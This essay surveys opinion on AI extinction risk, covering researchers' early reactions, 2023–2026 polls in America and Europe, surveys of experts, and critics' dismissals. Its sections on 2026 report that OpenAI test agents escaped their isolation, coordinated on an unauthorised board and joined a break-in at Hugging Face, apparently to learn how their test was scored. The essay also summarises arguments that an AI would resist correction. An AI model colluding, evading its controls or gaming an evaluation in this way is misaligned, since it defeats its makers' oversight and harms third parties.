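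That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine could be far more capable than people and pursue almost any goal, and that it would have reason to resist correction. Bill Gates recommended it on the cover. In October Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

Many AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy", and some wrote off Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that came before deep learning. Deep learning, in which networks of simple units learn from large amounts of data, had begun to beat every rival method in 2012. Its three best-known figures, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, played down the danger. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying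 about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The celebrities can't have caused this reaction, because Russell's colleagues had responded to his warning in much the same way before Hawking or Musk joined in. The researchers' methods had also just started to work after decades out of fashion, and few of them wanted to hear that success might be dangerous, a motive that had little to do with films.

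One researcher who entered the field in those years to work on deep learning recalls that by 2016 colleagues had mostly stopped mocking him. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that sounded interesting and described their own work, such as computer vision. If he asked whether they worried about extinction, they said not really. He felt that they were politely avoiding the subject of his beliefs, as if he belonged to a cult. He had thought the subject was finally becoming mainstream, and was disappointed.

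His colleagues had become more polite, but they still didn't think the concern needed an answer, which suggests that a concern can stay fringe after the ridicule stops. This is one man's recollection, and he had reason to notice indifference. There were also real gains in the same years. Musk gave $10m for safety research in January 2015. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. Bengio went from calling the concern nonsense to thinking that a few people should work on it. The publicity of 2014 therefore seems to have brought in money and made the subject an acceptable speciality, without persuading most researchers that it mattered.

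### From the pause letter to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from text to predict the next word), in November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Tegmark helped to found, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio were among more than 1,000 early signatories. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, said the new systems had convinced him that machines might soon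 become more intelligent than people, but they did not convince LeCun.

This was the largest conversion of experts in the subject's history, and Hinton attributed it to what the machines could do. Publicity spread news of the conversion. At a British government summit that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned potential "catastrophic" harm from advanced AI.

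In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book became a bestseller, though the machines they warned about did not exist.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and concluded that they had probably carried out the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they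 were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody died, and the agents were not trying to seize power, but reporters now had a real case of AI agents acting together against their makers' wishes.

On 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at both companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he wrote on X that neither was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that days later a senior safety researcher who had been his colleague publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios carried it. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called for the industry to slow down. Sam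 Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed, but President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

Three days later, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's view that the public mood signals a "tech-skeptical realignment" of American politics.

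### How far belief rose, and when

Polls from before 2026 show that the earlier publicity did not start a steady rise in concern. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. The most useful poll series on extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might wipe out the human race.

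YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter. In a second YouGov survey of 1,989 adults on 20 November, after the extinction statement and the British summit, the share was 43%. It was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, which used nearly the same wording and is described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern seems to have drifted down for a year and a half after the publicity of 2023, though differences between the samples may account for some of this. In mid-2025, YouGov reported that concern about extinction had risen since March of that year.

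The question encourages people to express worry, since it names a frightening outcome and asks how much it concerns them. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults on 14 April 2023 and asked about worry in general and the likelihood of extinction. About 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. About 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, fewer than chose any of the other four threats listed.

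Pollsters asked again in the weeks after Coxon's resignation and got headline figures that look far apart. Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,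 oppose more data centers*.

The figures agree much more closely for the stronger answers. In Quinnipiac's poll 38% were very concerned, in Politico's 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, and in the October poll 33% saw a high risk. About a third of Americans therefore seem to regard extinction as a serious danger. Roughly another third will accept it as a possibility if offered a mild enough answer.

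Two other polls were more about control than extinction. YouGov polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and found that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

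These results are poor evidence that Coxon or the break-in suddenly changed public opinion. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo News in October 2025, nine months before the agents attacked Hugging Face, 53% of 1,770 adults already said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. That question was about daily life, so the break-in and the warnings may still have affected how people thought about catastrophe. The Politico poll also came right after the most intense week of coverage, when any effect should have been near its peak.

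Americans did not need to trust the leaders of AI companies to think their warnings were sincere. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. In Politico's, about half thought that leaders who warned of human extinction meant what they said, and only 26% called the warnings marketing.

### Why some polls show agreement and others a gap

Some commentators have read the polls as proof of national unity, while others have read the same polls as the start of a party split. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, stressed how close the two sides were. The table compares polls that report results by party, ideology or vote.

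| Poll | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Democrats 51% | Republicans 50% | 1 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
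| Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats about 75% | Republicans about 50% | about 25 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of extinction | Democrats 40% | Republicans 24% | 16 |

Much of the disagreement about which political side worries more about AI comes from when the polls were taken. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals about that outcome. Pew's analysis, reposted by prorevnews (2026), found a similar pattern for AI in general, with Republicans the more worried party since 2021. The share of Republicans who were worried then fell by nine points after 2023 while the Democrats' share rose, and the two were equal in June 2025. A poll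 taken at such a point shows no gap, even if the parties are moving apart. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, also found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, using data that Travis M. dates to October 2025 in the study's technical report.

The size of the gap also depends on which groups are compared. Self-described liberals and conservatives are further apart politically than Democrats and Republicans as a whole, so comparing them tends to show a wider gap. Politico instead grouped people by how they voted in 2024, which leaves out everyone who didn't vote.

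Democrats and Republicans differ less over the dangers of AI than over what Trump has said or done about it. The Associated Press found that most people in both parties thought it important to keep AI under human control, and CBS News found that fears of AI acting on its own did not closely follow party. The gap was about 25 points on whether AI is developing too fast, a question closer to Trump's own position because he opposes a slowdown. The widest divide came when ABC and the Post asked about Trump's handling of AI. 92% of Democrats disapproved and 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved, while other Republicans split almost evenly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) fits this pattern less well, because it found a 24-point gap on whether the risks are very serious, though "AI risks" can cover jobs, data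 centres and anything else people dislike about AI.

The strength of a question's wording explains less of the partisan gap than one might expect. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by vote. Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17% chose "almost certain", but 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters. Naming AI may matter more. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. That gap is narrower than the one in YouGov's 2026 results for AI, though those results compare liberals with conservatives.

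A gap of 16 or 17 points is close to the 20 points that separated the parties on the human causes of climate change in 2001. On climate, though, belief among Republicans fell, whereas on YouGov's extinction question concern has so far risen among liberals and stayed at about 45% among conservatives since 2023. It has held there through three years of publicity, followed by a president of the conservatives' own party calling the warnings a hoax. The rise among liberals could come from the news itself or from distrust of Trump and the companies that work with him, and these polls can't separate the two. Neither party may have an established advantage on AI yet. In October 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle it, 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans, though in April the two parties had been roughly level.

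### Polls from other countries

Surveys from the last two months of 2026 show that people outside America share the fear. In Germany, the technology industry association Bitkom surveyed 1,006 people aged 16 and over, and etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 49% feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. Bitkom, as an industry association, would have little reason to inflate that figure. The fear was more common among people over 65 (61%) than among those under 30 (34%). Yet 56% of Germans saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, and 92% wanted every AI system to have an emergency off switch.

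Russian Field polled 1,800 Russians online on 3–6 November. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called fears of AI escaping human control definitely justified and 41% called them somewhat justified. Here too, older people were more worried than younger people (68% to 49%). Among Americans, by contrast, those under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60.

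The Czech agency STEM/MARK asked 512 people to choose which future they expected from AI, rather than to rate how much they feared it. Aktuálně.cz's *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu* reports that 31% expected AI to escape human control and act against people. Another 12% expected it to escape control but be good for humanity, 21% thought it would stay under control, and 15% expected its development to be sharply limited or stopped. Offering pleasant alternatives gives people less reason to choose the alarming one, and the Czech figure is close to the third of Americans who chose the stronger answers.

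### What AI researchers believe

The largest survey of researchers' views dates from October 2023, before most of the events that made the subject famous. Katja Grace and her colleagues got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control future AI systems, the median was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. Most respondents also thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

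In 2016 Grace and other colleagues had asked researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction. The two figures don't establish a trend because the questions differ, but there is no sign in them that seven years of films, celebrities and open letters had made researchers more dismissive. Nor had ChatGPT made the typical researcher much more alarmed, though it had alarmed Hinton. Researchers with strong feelings in either direction may have been more likely to reply. In the smaller 2025 survey of experts, which tested knowledge of terms such as "instrumental convergence", 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

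Public and expert opinion on the risk of extinction from AI are closer than the headline figures suggest. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate, and many people would call a 5% chance of extinction high. Neither group treats the idea as absurd. The public is less optimistic about AI as a whole, and 57% of Americans told ABC and the Post that it is bad for society.

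### Whether knowledge and priority rose too

In 2004 pollsters asked Britons whether they had heard of nanotechnology and then asked them to define it, which fewer could do. Pollsters studying AI risk mostly ask how worried people are and seldom ask them to explain what could go wrong. In the survey from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. But self-assessment is a weak substitute for asking people to explain the risk, because those who claim to know a lot may have read the arguments or may just have strong opinions.

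Polls also don't show clearly whether people who use AI worry about it more. An early YouGov poll found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey of 1,221 adults by Chapman University in California, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The questions were different, and the early users were probably unusual in following the subject. Millions of people have since started using chatbots for homework and emails, which teaches them little about the argument for AI risk.

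Poll questions that separate one danger from another give the best clues to what people understand. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. In Germany, 80% saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, far more than feared an AI that acted by itself. So when 73% of Americans say they are concerned about human survival, many are probably thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than the loss of control that Good and Bostrom described. Fear of misuse is sensible, and many who worry about AI risk share it, but it rests on a different argument and calls for different remedies.

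Some people still turn to film when they talk about AI risk. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its October poll, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people related to it. He mentioned the film in earnest, and it gave him a way to talk about the danger, but it contained no information about how likely that danger was or what anyone could do about it. He felt there was nothing he could do himself.

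Concern about extinction has had little effect on voters' political priorities. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would change this.

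The poll came before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI may rank higher now. But data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, were the AI issue that became prominent in the autumn's election campaigns. In October 72% of Americans opposed building one in their own community, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

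## How AI risk is dismissed, and by whom

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 prompted rebuttals as well as worry. Within two weeks a cognitive scientist, a science writer, a political scientist and a technology journalist had each published an essay telling readers not to expect extinction. Some critics that autumn challenged the argument for AI risk, while others tied it to things readers already distrusted, such as Hollywood, corporate advertising and cults.

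One can tell whether a dismissal answers the argument for AI risk by checking it against the argument's three main claims: companies may build AI far more capable than people, nobody can reliably make it pursue what its makers intend, and an AI with other goals would resist correction and might succeed. Giving a reason to doubt any of these claims answers at least part of the case, while showing only that the people making them are odd or rich does not.

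### Science fiction

In the British magazine *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball traces the fear of rebellious machines from *Frankenstein* (1818) through the Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. He thinks the AI industry has exploited this tradition, and that audiences were therefore ready to believe Geoffrey Hinton when he told the BBC that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

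Science fiction may explain why people find the danger from AI easy to imagine, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The Spaceguard asteroid search, for example, took its name from a novel and found real asteroids.

Other critics use "science fiction" to mean that the warnings lack evidence, which is a better objection. In November 2026 the magazine WIRED asked specialists in fields from computer security to education about the dangers of AI. One was Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety specialist now at the AI Now Institute. According to Mediafax's Romanian summary, *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she said people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, whereas concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. Her example of a concrete danger was the use of AI models to run nuclear systems, which she thought could cause catastrophic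 failures.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz on two 2023 forecasts. In one, nine expert forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In the other, 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The questions and dates differ, but Véliz thinks the gap shows that forecasters are "clueless". She also thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

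If forecasters are clueless, nobody should be confident in a figure of 10% or in one near zero. Even a 0.38% risk, applied to about eight billion people, gives an average of some 30 million deaths by 2100, or about 400,000 a year. The comparable average for asteroid impacts was 3,000 a year, and the US government pays to reduce that risk. However, astronomers calculated their figure from known rates of impact, while the AI figure is only a judgement.

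Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the danger is distant. He told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we are very far away" and that he would worry far more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so. His objection addresses the argument because it denies that dangerous capability is near. No present system has come close to causing the disaster he was talking about, but the Hugging Face break-in had by then shown that agents could act against their makers' wishes.

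### Company marketing

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found they could avoid regulation better by drawing attention to future dangers that only they could control. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some of them called for a moratorium on new models, which none of them observed. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the warning that AI could cause extinction and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the act. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, doubts there was a secret plan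 and thinks executives simply saw that the story worked.

The sequence of events he describes has other explanations. France, Germany and Italy also wanted lighter rules for large models, partly to help European companies. The act that passed in 2024 kept its rules for present uses such as hiring software and put extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. If the warnings were meant to spare those models from regulation, they were not very effective.

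The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. Tobacco companies disputed independent scientists' finding that smoking was harmful, while AI companies and many independent scientists give the same warning. A commercial motive could explain why Sam Altman talks about extinction, but not why Hinton left Google to do so or why Yoshua Bengio, who runs no AI company, wants development to slow down.

Stephen Messer, who co-founded a company that sells AI software to businesses, suspects the motives of people outside the AI companies as well. Messer (2026) argues in *The death of humanity*, published by Fortune, that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. He says they predicted mass unemployment until about 2023, then switched to predicting extinction when the jobs did not disappear. American unemployment was still about 4.5% in August 2026,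 and he cites a study by Anthropic's economists that found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI.

Messer's evidence on jobs is relevant to forecasts about jobs. The switch he describes did not happen. He dates it to late 2023, but I. J. Good wrote about uncontrollable machines in 1965, Nick Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and the statement on extinction appeared in May 2023. Messer also sells AI, so his test of motives would count against him too.

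Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, gave the most direct reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing. He pointed out that they had led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. If this was marketing, he wrote, it was "a massive failure". He allowed that whistleblowers can get podcast appearances and book deals by speaking out, and he thought the percentages were guesswork.

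Kantrowitz expected the warnings to hurt the companies' share sales, but Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at 17% above their offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The warnings evidently deterred investors less than he expected. This weakens his argument from self-interest, but it doesn't show that the warnings were insincere.

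### The record of past alarms

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists failed prophecies from the past century. After the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that governments exaggerate threats, sees AI as the latest subject for people who need something to be alarmed about. Palladium likewise suggests that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply.

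The usual reply to comparisons with past false alarms is that those alarms had far less support from experts. An investor told a New York Times conference in 2024 that people had once thought "everything from trains to electricity" would end the world. A supporter of AI safety looked into this and found that Victorians feared railway travel would drive passengers mad and New Yorkers feared electrocution by overhead wires, but she found no predictions of the end of the world. Palladium, though sceptical about apocalypses, also concluded that no popular prediction of this kind preceded the First World War. When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it might create a black hole, physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. AI researchers have reached no such agreement, and the median respondent in the largest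 survey of them gave catastrophe a 5% chance.

This reply works for trains and electricity but not for nuclear weapons, which alarmed many of the physicists who had built them. There are two better answers to Mueller. First, anyone who reads a list of extinction warnings belongs to a species that has survived, so the list can't include one that came true, however dangerous the past was. Second, some of the disasters on his list may have been averted because people acted on the warnings, which then looked mistaken (the prevention paradox). Mueller himself agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and people who warn about AI are asking society to make that decision.

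Mueller's sharpest criticism is that forecasts stated as probabilities are hard to discredit. Morgenthau lost credibility because he was certain, but someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years can claim in 2036 to have been "90 percent right". Suppose a reader thinks that forecast and the view that extinction within the decade is practically impossible are equally likely to be correct. If humanity survives to 2036, the reader's confidence in the forecast should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because the forecast itself gave survival a 90% chance. So Mueller is right that a quiet decade would hardly test it. But this is true of any unlikely danger, including a house fire, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% can't honestly claim more. Readers have to judge such a forecaster by other predictions with nearer dates.

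### Warnings that now carry dates

For years few warnings about AI named a date, and neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement of 2023 did. The AI safety supporter who had looked into trains asked sceptics on Twitter for a specific forecast of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody sent one that she thought qualified, though she conceded that one small protest group had made exaggerated claims about existing models.

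This has changed. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its title names the year that its writers then thought the single most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In one of its endings an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts five months earlier. Its main new evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before. These are the main dated warnings of that autumn:

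| Who | What they said | When the date passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | AI could take over the entire internet in 6–12 months | September 2027 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Very worried" that people may lose control of the future in 3–12 months | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher by 2027, and a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | End of 2027 |
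| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | About 2030 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | More than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | September 2036 |

Only the AI Futures Project has made a forecast that could clearly fail soon. If 2028 begins without AI that can do all office work, a reader should lose about as much confidence in the group as they would in someone who had given Ehrlich's famines even odds. Amodei and Lifland said what could happen or what worried them, so an uneventful 2027 would not strictly prove them wrong. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* ignored a similar distinction, and critics of these warnings may do the same.

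The Irish Times combined two of these warnings into one that nobody made. It reported that a whistleblower at Anthropic had put the chance of all humans dying by the next football World Cup, in 2030, at more than 10%. Coxon gave no odds, and Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his for a ten-year period. Readers who remember the newspaper's version in 2031 may think the warning has expired, although Hubinger's period will have five years left.

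Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, avoided the problem in a lecture that November. He told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, which is as alarming as anything in the table but can't be disproved by any single year.

A much older forecast did expire that month. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that population growth would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), researchers met in Vienna that day to discuss threats to civilisation, including superintelligent computers, and many laughed at von Foerster's date.

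### The charge of religion, and an attack

Some critics compare concern about AI risk to religious faith. Salvaggio (2025) wrote in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that attending a conference on the subject was like going to a church service for someone else's faith. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the *New York Times Book Review* had likened Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller to Scientology. After Coxon's resignation, Arc Digital published a harsher version, alleging that a small group with near-religious certainty dominates the industry's idea of AI safety and comparing part of the group's internal culture to a sex cult.

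People's private lives are not evidence about whether a machine would resist correction. Critics called Drexler's followers a cult too, but the best objections to his assemblers were about their design. The cult charge does raise the useful question of whether the estimates are independent. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes a very odd niche community in which everyone has a personal probability of extinction. If fifty friends settle on similar numbers after years of talking to each other, they provide much less evidence than fifty strangers would. The way to check is to ask people outside the group, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did. Its median was lower than many insiders' figures, but concern about the danger was not confined to the group.

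Critics have also blamed warnings of catastrophe for violence. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had earlier told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and that he had a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. She also cites a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity after taking part in online forums where AI risk is a common concern. She notes that the leader does not represent those forums.

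Abrams argues that people who think the end is near will accept greater risks and may drop ordinary moral rules, as followers of Islamic State did. This is plausible for a few individuals. But a 2022 poll she cites found that nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times, and hardly any of them attacked anyone. The belief is therefore far from enough to cause violence by itself, and two cases are too few to show that warnings about AI have made violence more common. Abrams does not ask companies to hide the risks, only to describe them soberly, and she leaves open whether the danger exists.

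### Distraction from present harms

Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Ball lists pollution of the internet with machine-made text, theft of creative work, data centres' heavy energy use, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who warns that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave the real holders of power alone. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a similar complaint from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. When an audience member told her that dangers such as chatbot addiction were already well known, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss only mass unemployment and human extinction.

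Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that a technology could kill everyone conclude that it must be valuable. He estimates that people who warn of doom have themselves raised close to a billion dollars, and says none of the safety work they funded has produced a working solution to the core problem. However, he defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career and believed Coxon was sincere.

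Psychologists can test whether worry about extinction crowds out other worries. Lawmakers' behaviour is also evidence, and in the United States it gives little support to critics who fear such crowding out. In the months after Coxon's warning, members of Congress drafted more rules for AI, and several of these, such as compulsory incident reporting and liability for harm AI systems do to third parties, would apply to ordinary harms too. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on the collapse of societies who spoke at the Vienna conference, does not think people must choose between the two concerns. He fears that AI will worsen surveillance and inequality, and that such problems combine to bring societies down.

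A danger can be real and still distract from other problems. The distraction argument is about where governments should direct their effort. To dismiss AI risk itself, critics would also have to show that the danger is negligible.

### Critics who engage the argument

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker refused because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. On 23 November he published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), in the online magazine Quillette. It opens with the deadly ending of *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three.

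Pinker had already argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it does not supply the end. In his view, people want to dominate each other because evolution favoured such motives in our ancestors, and engineers have no reason to build them into a machine. He also found the usual stories of AI disaster incoherent. In them, a machine brilliant enough to rearrange the world is too stupid to understand what its makers meant, and the makers are clever enough to build it but too foolish to test it first.

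Pinker's argument answers the film version, in which machines hate us, but only part of the argument for AI risk. Those who make that argument agree with him that intelligence and goals are separate, and use this as a premise. They say a machine would not need a lust for power to seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal. They fear that training might give it a slightly wrong goal, which it would keep pursuing even though it knew what its makers had meant. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, since engineers do test and fix what they find. But tests may not stay reliable, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

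Marcus has never seen anyone explain in a sophisticated way how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, and he found this part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing. People who worry about AI often reply that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him. But the champion starts with the same pieces as the novice, while a machine would start a war without factories or soldiers and would depend on people for electricity. Marcus's objection makes extinction look less likely than a disaster that kills many people, and nobody has fully answered it.

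In November, two writers who had spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom turned to AI in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. "P(doom)" is slang for a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The writers admit they have no special knowledge of AI. They doubt that it is close to acting on its own motives, and they see little sign that the agents at Hugging Face did so. But they accept that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage, and they want experts to trace each path to catastrophe and check the assumptions, which is the sort of scrutiny Drexler asked for and didn't get.

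### What people with power did

The most powerful person to dismiss the warnings was President Trump, who called them a hoax. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he regards the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, and resists anything that might hinder it. In September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. He encouraged what he called "self-policing".

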